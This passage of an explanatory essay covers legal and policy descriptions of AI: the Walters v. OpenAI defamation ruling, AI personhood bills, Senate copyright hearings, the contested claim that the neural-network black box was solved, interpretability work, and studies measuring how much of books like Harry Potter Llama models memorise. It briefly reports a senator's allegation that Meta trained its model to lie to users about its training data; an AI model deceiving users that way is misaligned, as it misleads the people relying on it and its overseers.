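Two days before the *Garcia* order, a Georgia judge decided a defamation case over a ChatGPT output that everyone agreed was false. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who writes about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary named Mark Walters, a radio host, as a man accused of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the story was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

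Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. She held that the statement had no defamatory meaning in law and that Walters could show neither fault nor recoverable damages. The users' knowledge that such systems make errors was relevant to the first ground, because a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as stating facts. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, Riehl had received a message from ChatGPT that it could not open his link, and he knew from experience that its answers were sometimes made up. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact.

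Here the parrot description serves as a defence, on the argument that everyone knows the machine strings words together and so nobody should believe it. The defence worked because Riehl was a sceptical professional who checked the output. It would work much less well if an employer looked up a job applicant and quietly rejected her. A company that advertises its chatbot as a source of answers would also find it awkward to argue that no reasonable person relies on those answers.

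In *Garcia*, Conway treated people's tendency to read too much into a chatbot's text as part of the alleged defect, while Cason treated a reader's ability to discount the text as a reason to reject the claim before her. The rulings are compatible because Cason was considering a journalist checking a lawsuit, while Conway was considering a 14-year-old in love with a fictional character.

Cason's second ground concerned fault, which in defamation law means the fault of whoever published the statement, not of the tool used to produce it. Walters, as a public figure, had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He argued that releasing a system known to make errors was enough to establish fault. Cason answered that this would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they had been. A developer can be careless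 even if its model has no grasp of truth and so cannot lie, so calling the model a stochastic parrot doesn't determine whether the developer was at fault.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his suit against Google over false statements by its AI tools. A judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, calls Starbuck's theory of actual malice "sensational". The theory involves a chatbot that allegedly "rats out" its maker, as the title of Calvert (2026), *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, suggests. The parrot description would help Google here, because if the model's output about Starbuck is false, its output about Google's intentions is poor evidence too, unless he can support it with documents or witnesses.

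### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws on whether AI can be a legal person, meaning an entity that can own property, make contracts and sue. Idaho barred personhood for AI in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids public bodies to recognise the personhood of AI, bodies of water, land, plants, the weather, astronomical objects or nonhuman animals.

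Newer bills also include claims about what AI systems are. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient". It would bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and would make people and businesses responsible for harm that AI systems cause. Legislators in Missouri proposed a similar bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, the same year.

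The parrot view is about meaning, while sentience is the capacity to feel, so the view does not imply that a model lacks sentience. Real parrots, for example, are sentient. Legal personhood does not currently depend on either understanding or sentience. Corporations are legal persons although they feel nothing, and the law treats dogs as property even though they feel pain. Utah's list of things that cannot be legal persons includes animals as well as rocks and rivers. A legislature can refuse personhood to AI for practical reasons, such as preventing companies from using it to avoid liability, without deciding whether a network understands or feels anything.

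That practical worry has some basis. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay, without needing a statute on sentience. A clause on responsibility like Ohio's would make that result certain, but the declaration of non-sentience adds little. It would also write a factual claim into law, which legislators would have to amend if the evidence changed.

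### Strict rules and light rules from one description

People who want strict rules argue that a stochastic parrot's output is unreliable and that nobody is accountable for it. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that American courts should hold the makers accountable. Unreliability is a matter of degree, so rules based on it should loosen for uses in which models become dependable. Greater accuracy doesn't solve the accountability problem, because a model that is right 999 times in a thousand still can't compensate the person it harms the other time, and courts or legislators have to decide who will.

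Advocates of light regulation argue that a machine that only predicts words has no aims and so poses no threat. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This argument may answer the fear that a chatbot will become hostile, but it doesn't address the harms described in the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", none of which required the machine to want anything. Kempt and Lavie worry that the parrot metaphor leads the public to underestimate these systems and may weaken demand for regulation.

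Opponents of regulation don't need to settle whether a model is a stochastic parrot either. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as speech is better than letting government decide which answers a model may give. This worry about officials would apply however much or little the model understood.

The law already has rules for dangerous things that understand very little. In most American states, someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the keeper took every precaution and regardless of what the tiger intended.

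## What legislators and governments have been told

Legislators heard most of these descriptions before judges ruled on them. In July 2023, three months before the first ruling in the artists' case against Stability AI, a Senate subcommittee on intellectual property heard sworn testimony about generative AI and copyright from five witnesses, none of them a machine-learning researcher. The witnesses included Ben Brooks, Stability's head of public policy, and Karla Ortiz, one of the artists suing the company.

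### Two Senate hearings

Brooks's evidence, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), combined two of the descriptions. He said that models study data "much like a person visiting an art gallery or library", and that they observe recurring patterns and do not store their training data. Two years later, three weeks after the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, a subcommittee on crime held its own hearing, on AI companies' use of pirated books. The record of that hearing is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026). Eight of the ten witnesses at the two hearings described what a model does or takes:

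| Witness | Position | Description | Rule sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Brooks, 2023 | Stability AI | A gallery visitor who learns patterns and stores nothing | Training is fair use; artists may opt out |
| Dana Rao, 2023 | Adobe | "Like the human brain", it learns from what it receives | Access to data, a "Do Not Train" tag, a right against impersonation |
| Matthew Sag, 2023 | Law professor | A student, not a scribe | Keep fair use as it is |
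| Karla Ortiz, 2023 | Artist | A technology that consumes artists' work and cannot forget it | Consent, credit, payment and disclosure |
| Jeffrey Harleston, 2023 | Universal Music Group | A system that appropriates artists' work | Licences and a federal right of publicity |
| David Baldacci, 2025 | Novelist | A machine that mixes up his books and returns them | Licences |
| Bhamati Viswanathan, 2025 | Law professor | A learner of syntax and structure, as people are | Licences |
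| Edward Lee, 2025 | Law professor | A finder of statistical relationships among words | Leave fair use to the courts |

Rao and Viswanathan both compared models to people, but neither concluded that training should be free. Rao used the comparison to explain why more data gives better answers and less bias, then told the senators that Adobe had trained its image generator, Firefly, on licensed pictures and works without copyright restrictions. Viswanathan said that models learn "how we learn language", but also that nobody who stole books from a shop to develop their mind could plead fair use.

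Sag used the student comparison more carefully than Brooks used the gallery visitor. He said that the copying happens when a developer assembles and prepares the training data, and that this copying needs a fair use justification. He said models "typically" do not copy the data literally, but that a badly trained one might produce an infringing cut-and-paste. He also told the senators that an AI system cannot be an author because it has no intellectual conception of its own, so the student in his comparison has no ideas. These qualifications matter because anyone with access to a model could check whether it met Sag's conditions, but no senator at the hearing asked whether any company's model did.

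Brooks's statement that the models store no training data also went unchallenged. Senator Alex Padilla came closest to challenging it when he asked how a system could technically unlearn a picture after an artist had opted out. Brooks answered that Stability removes such pictures before it trains a new model, but that some releases are adjusted versions of an older model and may keep its "basic knowledge". Ortiz had already said that trained models cannot forget, adding that she was an artist relaying what experts had told her. Senator Thom Tillis compared working out what is in a language model to taking attendance in a dark classroom.

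Brooks doubted that the recent advances in AI would have been possible without fair use and a culture of open learning. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Rao whether a company could train a sophisticated model without using copyrighted works it had no consent for, and he replied that Adobe had done so. He had earlier admitted that his engineers had to do extra work to reach the quality they wanted. Adobe's Firefly is good evidence about image generators, but language models need far more varied material, and Adobe's experience does not settle whether licences could supply it.

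The 2025 hearing had much better evidence about how companies got their books. Senator Josh Hawley displayed messages in which Meta's engineers discussed downloading pirated books, and one wrote that doing this from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". The messages had become public through the authors' lawsuit against Meta, and their lawyer, Maxwell Pritt, testified at the hearing. In *Testimony of Maxwell V. Pritt*, Pritt (2025) called the downloads probably the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in the country's history. Proving that claim requires server records and emails, but no knowledge of what the weights contain.

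The evidence about the models themselves was thinner. Baldacci said that his son had asked ChatGPT for a plot in his style, and that it produced three pages with his plot lines, twists and character names in about five seconds. He concluded that someone must have fed it his novels. The three pages do not prove this, because reviews, publishers' blurbs and fan sites also contain plots and names. But he was probably right, since he had also seen a database listing his books and understood that companies had conceded using at least 44 of them. A better test would be to ask the model for wording that appears only in the books. Lee told the senators that if ChatGPT could so easily generate copies of Baldacci's novels, the authors should put those copies in their complaint.

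Hawley also said that Meta had trained its model "to lie to users" about its training data. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so a researcher could have examined how they answer such questions, but no witness addressed the claim. Senator Peter Welch described his TRAIN Act, which avoids the technical dispute. It would require AI companies to tell a copyright owner who reasonably suspects infringement what training material they had used.

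### The White House, Westminster and Brussels

A week after Hawley's hearing, President Trump made the learning argument to a technology industry audience at an AI summit in Washington. He said that a person who reads an article gains knowledge without breaking copyright law, and that AI companies could not be expected to make a deal for every article and book. He also accepted that nobody may copy or plagiarise an article. That exception could matter a great deal, because developers copy every article they train on and some models can reproduce parts of them, both of which Trump's comparison treats as reading.

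The AI plan that the White House published the same day did not mention copyright. In its March 2026 proposals for federal AI legislation, the White House said it believed that training does not infringe copyright, but it recommended leaving the question to the courts. Six months later, the Justice Department argued for the companies' position in the OpenAI litigation.

In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models in 2023. Brooks appeared at its first session too, but this time the panel included Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. OpenAI told the committee in writing that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. This argument from necessity does not depend on whether a model learned, compressed or parroted that material. Its weakness is that needing something does not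 usually entitle a company to have it free. The committee's report briefly explained what a large language model is and concluded that technology companies should not use rightsholders' material commercially without permission or payment (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024).

The British government at first favoured a rule like the EU's, under which companies could train on published works unless the owner objected. Most respondents to its consultation opposed this, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The same month, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking AI companies to list the protected works they use and to pay for them. Both debates were mainly about whether the author or the company has to act first and who pays, and neither question depends much on how one describes the weights.

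### The claim that the "black box" was solved

People call neural networks black boxes because a developer can read every weight in one and still not know why it gave a particular answer. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, told President Biden that this was no longer a problem, and it later told the UK Parliament the same. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the firm as saying that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". That page accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign to stop the development of superhuman AI and therefore have reason to stress how little anyone understands these systems.

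Their account matches what Martin Casado, one of the firm's partners, wrote. In December 2023 he took part in a forum on AI risk, one of a series of private meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised for senators. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, said that recent advances by the industry "have now solved this problem", but did not name any of the advances.

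Casado was arguing against limits on open models, which anyone may download and modify. He said that open-source software is safer than closed software because thousands of people read the code and find its flaws. But the code that runs an open model is short, and most of the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody can read for flaws the way a programmer reads code. Publishing the weights would allow the public scrutiny he described only if researchers could explain them, so his comparison with software depends on the claim about the black box. His other arguments, such as that university researchers need open models and that strict rules favour large companies, do not depend on that claim.

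Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, also signed the letter to Biden, along with the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others. LeCun had testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee in favour of open AI a few weeks earlier, and Meta gave away the weights of its own models.

Researchers objected at once to the claim about the black box. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team studying the inner workings of models, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. Casado later conceded, when pressed, that it was not true. Carmack said that he had not proofread the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he did not care much about the issue. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

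In May 2024, by contrast, a UK House of Commons committee called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge of AI, because the reasoning behind an output "may be unknowable", Wired-Gov reports. If regulators cannot inspect that reasoning or get an explanation of it from developers, they have to rely more on testing what a system does.

Researchers had made real progress, and one experiment shows how much. Many chatbots used to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, recorded which parts of a small Llama model became active as it answered, and had a second model summarise in English what usually activated each part. Some of the most active parts responded to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. They had found and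 removed one cause of one mistake, but had not explained how the model does arithmetic.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described the problems the field had yet to solve. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) reported that Nanda's team had moved that year from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to narrower problems on which it could measure progress.

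Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Lindsey added that the matter has become more urgent because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The admission of difficulty came three years after Andreessen Horowitz told governments that the problem was solved, and it is more credible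 because Anthropic would benefit commercially from being able to say that it fully understood its products.

### Renaming AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean artificial intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say "Super Intelligence"* (2026), explains that the order does not change the legal definition. Congress adopted that definition in 2020, and many federal rules use it. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. That includes a program that ranks job applications or forecasts the wheat harvest.

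AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people at almost everything. An official document about "Super Intelligence" in hiring may now concern a simple CV filter, and nobody had to show that the systems deserved the name. A reader who knows only the research meaning will misjudge the document. Agencies' legal duties stay the same, but judges and legislators get many of their descriptions of AI from agencies' documents.

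Critics had complained about the old name too. Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, told a roundtable of House Democrats in 2023 that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term. She preferred "automation", which prompts legislators to ask what a company is automating and who benefits. The same month, Coldicutt and McGrath (2023), in *How will AI large language models shape the future*, told the Lords committee that "AI" covers so many products that high-level policy discussions can overlook language models altogether. The new name doesn't narrow the category, and it makes the systems in it sound more capable.

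### How a hearing, a consultation and a trial test a claim

Brooks told a 97-minute Senate hearing that Stability's models do not store their training data, and the same claim, in substance, was later made at an English trial. Lying to Congress under oath is a crime, but this deters only deliberate falsehoods, and a prosecutor could hardly disprove a comparison between a model and a gallery visitor. The committee accepted letters afterwards, including one from the technology trade association CCIA (2023), which wrote that existing copyright law already covers AI. The senators also sent written questions, but the first one in Sag (2023), *Answers to Questions*, concerns other countries' policies, not how models work.

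Committees can do better by inviting different witnesses. In September 2024, another Senate subcommittee heard from former staff of AI companies, including Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). But a senator with a few minutes for questions can rarely do more than ask a witness to repeat a claim.

An agency has more time. The US Copyright Office took 21 months from its call for comments to its report on AI training, and its staff could compare thousands of submissions and notice that Meta had described training both as similar to human learning and as an extraction of statistics. But they had no model to examine and could not question Meta's engineers under oath. The Office published its reasoning, so outsiders could find the weak points.

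In a trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its experts. The February 2023 email about models that replicated logos and copyrighted artworks emerged this way in the Getty case. A Stability employee sent it five months before Brooks testified. The email does not show that Brooks knew about the problem, and his statement was true of most of the training data. But the senators had no way to learn about the exceptions. By the time of the trial, experts for both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion had memorised some pictures.

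Casado's claim would have fared badly under the same procedure. In England, an expert witness's duty to the court overrides any duty to the party paying them, and in the United States judges can exclude expert opinions that lack a reliable basis. An opposing lawyer would have asked him which advances had solved the problem and would have called someone like Nanda to reply.

Courts examine only what the parties dispute. Because Getty conceded the storage question, nobody searched the weights for its photographs. A Senate committee or the Copyright Office could have asked for that search despite the concession, but neither has the staff or equipment to do it.

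## Whether training works are inside the weights

Nobody searched Stable Diffusion's weights for Getty's photographs, but researchers have searched other models for particular books, one at a time. They can't read a text directly from the weights, so they calculate how probable the weights make it. That probability also indicates how much of the text the model holds.

### From probability to bits

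For someone who has the model, a token of probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits to record. Over a passage those costs add up:

cost of passage in bits = −log₂ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)

chance that sampling produces it verbatim = 2 to the power of −cost

If a model gives every token in a fifty-token passage (about 37 words) a probability of 0.95, the passage takes about 3.7 bits to encode using the model, and sampling produces it word for word about 8% of the time. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the passage takes about 166 bits and the chance is one in 10⁵⁰, so in practice sampling never produces it. Even a good model would be expected to give a token a probability of 0.1 at a point in a sentence where ten continuations are equally sensible.

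Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, uses a model's predictions to compress text into a file. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) calls it the standard way to make a compressor out of a predictive model. The program starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice of the token that actually comes next, divides that slice among the candidates for the following token, and repeats this to the end of the text. Then it writes one binary number that falls inside the last slice. The more likely the text, the wider that slice and the fewer digits the number needs. Anyone with the same model can use the number to repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly.

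Training a language model reduces the number of bits needed to encode text using its predictions. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers of language models are therefore, in effect, training compressors. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested several models on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photographs and recorded speech. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, shrank the Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Although Chinchilla was trained almost entirely on text, it also shrank the photographs to less than half their size and the speech to about a fifth, beating PNG and FLAC, formats designed for pictures and sound. It could not shrink random data.

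Chinchilla's weights almost certainly did not contain the photographs and recordings it compressed. It compressed them well because it picked up their regularities as it processed them. Good compression is therefore not evidence that a model's weights contain the compressed data.

The experiment also shows how a compressor differs from an archive. Recovering the Wikipedia text requires the weights and a further file of about 83 megabytes that records where the text differed from the model's predictions. Delétang and colleagues found that, counting the weights as part of the compressed file, Chinchilla needed 140 times as much space as the original gigabyte. An archive returns a document when given something short, such as a file name. At the other extreme, Lemley and Cooper observe, Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types in the play. Language models fall between the two,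 at a different point for each work, so the useful question is how much a person has to enter to get a given work.

### How much fits in the file

Emad Mostaque's own figures for Stable Diffusion were two billion training pictures totaling a hundred terabytes and a model file of two to four gigabytes. That leaves one to two bytes for each picture, compared with an average of 50,000 bytes originally. One to two bytes (8 to 16 bits) is too little even to give each picture its own serial number, which would take 31 bits.

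So the file can't hold the whole collection. But one to two bytes per picture is an average, and widely copied pictures affect the weights much more than others. If Stable Diffusion held a thousand such pictures in full, at 50,000 bytes each, they would fill 50 megabytes, between 1% and 3% of the file, and the other pictures would still average one to two bytes each. The average therefore can't show whether a particular picture is stored.

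People often quote a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter for language models. The number comes from a 2025 study by John Morris and colleagues, who derived it from small models trained under conditions quite unlike those at the large companies. Some of the press coverage turned it into a general claim, and Lemley and Cooper warn against treating it as a fact about commercial systems. Other researchers have estimated that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and those figures also depend on the model, the data and the method.

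Even if the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter held for large models, it would not settle whether a model contains a given novel. Llama 3.1 70B would have room for about 31 gigabytes of memorised material. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so that is one bit for every sixty tokens, far too little to store the whole training set. But *The Great Gatsby* has about 270,000 characters, and would take up some 22 kilobytes if it compressed as well as Wikipedia did. If the average book were that long, all of Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta trained on, would fit into less than 5 gigabytes. It would still fit in the 31 gigabytes if the average book were three times as long.

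### Searching for two hundred books

Researchers have to test individual books to find out whether a model's weights contain them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested fourteen models that anyone can download on 200 books from Books3. They drew half of the books at random and picked the rest to include famous titles, obscure ones and books by the authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey*.

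The team cut each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, each starting ten characters after the one before, which gives about 27,000 stretches for *The Great Gatsby*. A program gave the model the first fifty tokens of each stretch and recorded the probability the model assigned to the fifty that follow in the book. This takes a single pass, instead of generating thousands of continuations and counting matches. The team treated a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. That threshold corresponds to about 10 bits of surprisal over the fifty tokens, or an average probability of 87% per token.

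The table gives the share of each of two books that lies within passages at or above three probability thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the Meta case. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
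| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

This method is impractical for copying a novel, since the prompts require half of the book. So the team also tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in a single run. They supplied the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let the model continue from its own output. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, the program added the next chapter heading. The output was the whole 304-page book with a 99.2% match, and because the decoding rule was deterministic, repeating the procedure gives the same text. Most of the differences were in spacing, italics and spelling. Books3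 contains the British edition, with "Mum", but the model printed "Mom", which suggests that it learned much of the text from American copies elsewhere in the training data.

The opening is six tokens long. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying any six takes around 100 bits. Apart from the chapter headings, the researchers supplied only this opening, and the model produced a little over 100,000 tokens.

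*Sandman Slim* gave a very different result. When prompted with the novel's first few sentences, the model wrote a fluent first-person story that was not Kadrey's text. But Lemley and Cooper note that it named the hero, James Stark, and gave his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. The model had kept some facts about the novel, and the researchers found none of its prose.

For most of the 200 books, the results in most of the models were like those for *Sandman Slim*. For David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly*, the tests found little beyond the copyright notice. Llama 3.1 70B memorised effectively all of *1984*, but only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, a rate that seems to fit the rare "bug" that defendants describe. Memorisation also depends on developers' choices. The method recovered about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B but only 5.8% and 3.9%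 from models of similar size by Alibaba and DeepSeek, and newer Llama models generally hold more of a given book than older ones.

Cooper and colleagues infer that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorisation, because each author would have to prove that a model had memorised their own book. The extent of memorisation differs even between books by the same author.

Llama 3.1 70B was later found to have memorised a good deal of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, a plaintiff in *Kadrey*. This seems to conflict with the finding in that case that Llama produced no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Both findings may be right, because the later method adds up many separate passages of about 37 words, each with its own prompt from the book. A reader could not obtain Coates's book this way, which matters for market harm, but much of it would still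 be in the weights.

A good model might guess fifty tokens correctly by luck, so the team ran two checks. They ran Coates's book through Microsoft's Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, and found only famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. They also ran the Llama models on books published in 2025, after those models' training data ended. Excluding copyright notices and well-known quotations, the most probable passage had a chance of about one in ten quadrillion, about ten trillion times lower than the team's threshold.

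Image generators show a similar mixture. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) describes 2023 experiments in which certain prompts produced pictures that matched single training photographs in pose, lighting, background and framing. The researchers compared outputs with the training set and counted only pairs that a person could not tell apart. Some of what image models repeat is trivial, such as the standard mannequin on which shops display T-shirts. Image models can also draw Super Mario in scenes that probably appear in no training picture. Because copyright protects the character, such a drawing may infringe even though it copies no particular image, and a search for memorised pictures would miss it.

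Researchers have also obtained long passages of copyrighted books from some commercial chatbots, though the amount varies greatly from one product to another.

### What counts as evidence

A model can output a sentence from its training data without having memorised it. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat a line of *Harry Potter*, it will, and it will also repeat a line she made up that morning. Some published tests have overlooked this in less obvious cases. One method searched for unusual prompts that would make a model produce a chosen sentence, and treated success as a sign of memorisation. It worked on a famous remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also worked on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2, the model used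 in the paper, had finished training.

Their remedy, which they published in July 2026, is a matched comparison. A researcher scores the disputed passage, then scores similar passages that the model cannot have seen, and asks how often the unseen ones do as well. With *N* unseen passages:

*p*-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (*N* + 1)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the disputed one, the value is 1 in 1,000. If the disputed passage were also new to the model, it would score highest in such a group only about once in a thousand tries.

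The team tested this on OLMo 2, a model whose developers have published its training data, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training period and 5,000 from entries dated after it. When asked for the next ten tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the older passages exactly and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could have been ordinary prediction. With fifty tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

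There is no population to sample for a single book, so the team compared books in pairs. They paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel by the same author in the same series, and removed the later book's quotations from Poe's "The Raven" because Llama had certainly seen the poem. The highest probability Llama gave to any remaining unseen passage became the threshold. Across four such pairs, the thresholds ran from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, so a fifty-token passage with a probability above about 10⁻²¹ (less than about 70 bits) is too predictable for the author's style to explain. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of Coates's book. Only one passage of *Killer Instinct* exceeded the threshold.

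Much of this memorised text cannot practically be extracted. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone who sampled a thousand answers a second would need about seven times the age of the universe to be fairly sure of seeing the passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a text extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison and someone could also produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that counts as memorised falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or to 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ.

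Standards like these have begun to matter in litigation. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), the computer scientist Cooper reports that current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing a March 2026 study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. The study reported that modified versions of leading models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. It counted every match of five words or more between the book and a body of generated text about a hundred times as long, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" would count. The usual minimum in this research is fifty tokens. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which gave the model names, events and their order. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported that the model had memorised 20–51% of the text, although no single answer matched more than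 20 consecutive words of the relevant passage.

Cooper led the development of rival measures, so is hardly a neutral judge of the study. But the missing comparison is a real gap, because the study did not test its method on books published after the models were trained. Cooper does not dismiss the whole study. Its longest unbroken match, around 460 words, is far too long to be a coincidence.

### Whether extraction shows a copy

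Haviv and colleagues accept that models encode information about their training data, but deny that extracting a work proves that the model contains a copy of it. In their view, a PDF or an MP3 is a copy because standard software turns it back into the work. An encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to arguably isn't one, though it holds just as much information. Similarly, an expert may be able to rebuild a deleted file from traces on a hard drive, and they argue that extraction experiments don't distinguish that drive from one on which the file is intact.

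Haviv's group compares extraction to using software to reconstruct a photograph from the brain activity of someone looking at it. The software was trained on natural images and fills in whatever the scan leaves unclear, so few people would say that the brain contains a copy of the photograph. According to the group, extraction also relies on outside knowledge, and the researchers who got lines of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model had prompted it with other lines from the book. The person who writes the prompt may then be the one who makes the copy. The group cites a US appeal court's ruling that subscribers to a remote recording service made the recordings, because they pressed the button and the company's system only carried out the command.

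They also argue that mathematics can't settle the question. Several proofs show that a system must retain some information about its training examples to learn certain tasks. None of them shows what that information is, and copyright depends on whether it is the author's expression.

In reply, Lemley and Cooper say that the analogy reverses cause and effect. Training determined whether the text is in the weights, and the prompt only determines whether anyone sees it. They add that extraction needs no second system like the scan software, and that control tests like those on the 2025 books are meant to rule out the prompt as the source. They also reject Haviv's suggestion that models mostly memorise generic or functional material, because researchers have now extracted so many novels.

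They are more sympathetic to the policy and would prefer a law that judged a model's output rather than its contents. But they doubt that American law already works this way. Courts have protected unpublished letters, for example, which shows that a work doesn't have to reach an audience to be protected.

The measurements suggest that each side is right about different texts. For more than half its length, *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B resembles the encrypted PDF, because the weights clearly make the wording more likely but nobody could get it out by sampling. *Harry Potter* in the same model is closer to an unlocked file. Haviv's group concede that some models do contain copies, such as those using the nearest-neighbour method, an old technique whose parameters are the training data. The dispute is therefore one of degree, which can reasonably be measured by the number of bits a user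 has to supply.

Between these extremes are works that a model reproduces perhaps once in a thousand attempts. Lemley and Cooper find it hard to say that the weights contain the one matching answer but not the other 999. If all possible answers counted as stored, a model that fits in one data centre would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet the matching answer may be a hundred thousand times more probable than any one of the others. They tentatively think that such a model holds the ingredients of a copy but not the copy itself.

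### Testing a disputed work

Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the Senate that "the model does not store its training data", which is true of most works in most models but false of some. The plaintiffs' claim that a model contains compressed copies of everything it trained on is false for any large model, because the weights lack the capacity to hold them. The statement that training extracts "statistical correlations" is true, but it doesn't settle whether a work is stored, since the correlations for *Harry Potter* are strong enough to reproduce the book. A defensible statement has to name the model, the work and the test. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, while researchers using current methods found almost nothing of *Sandman Slim* in it.

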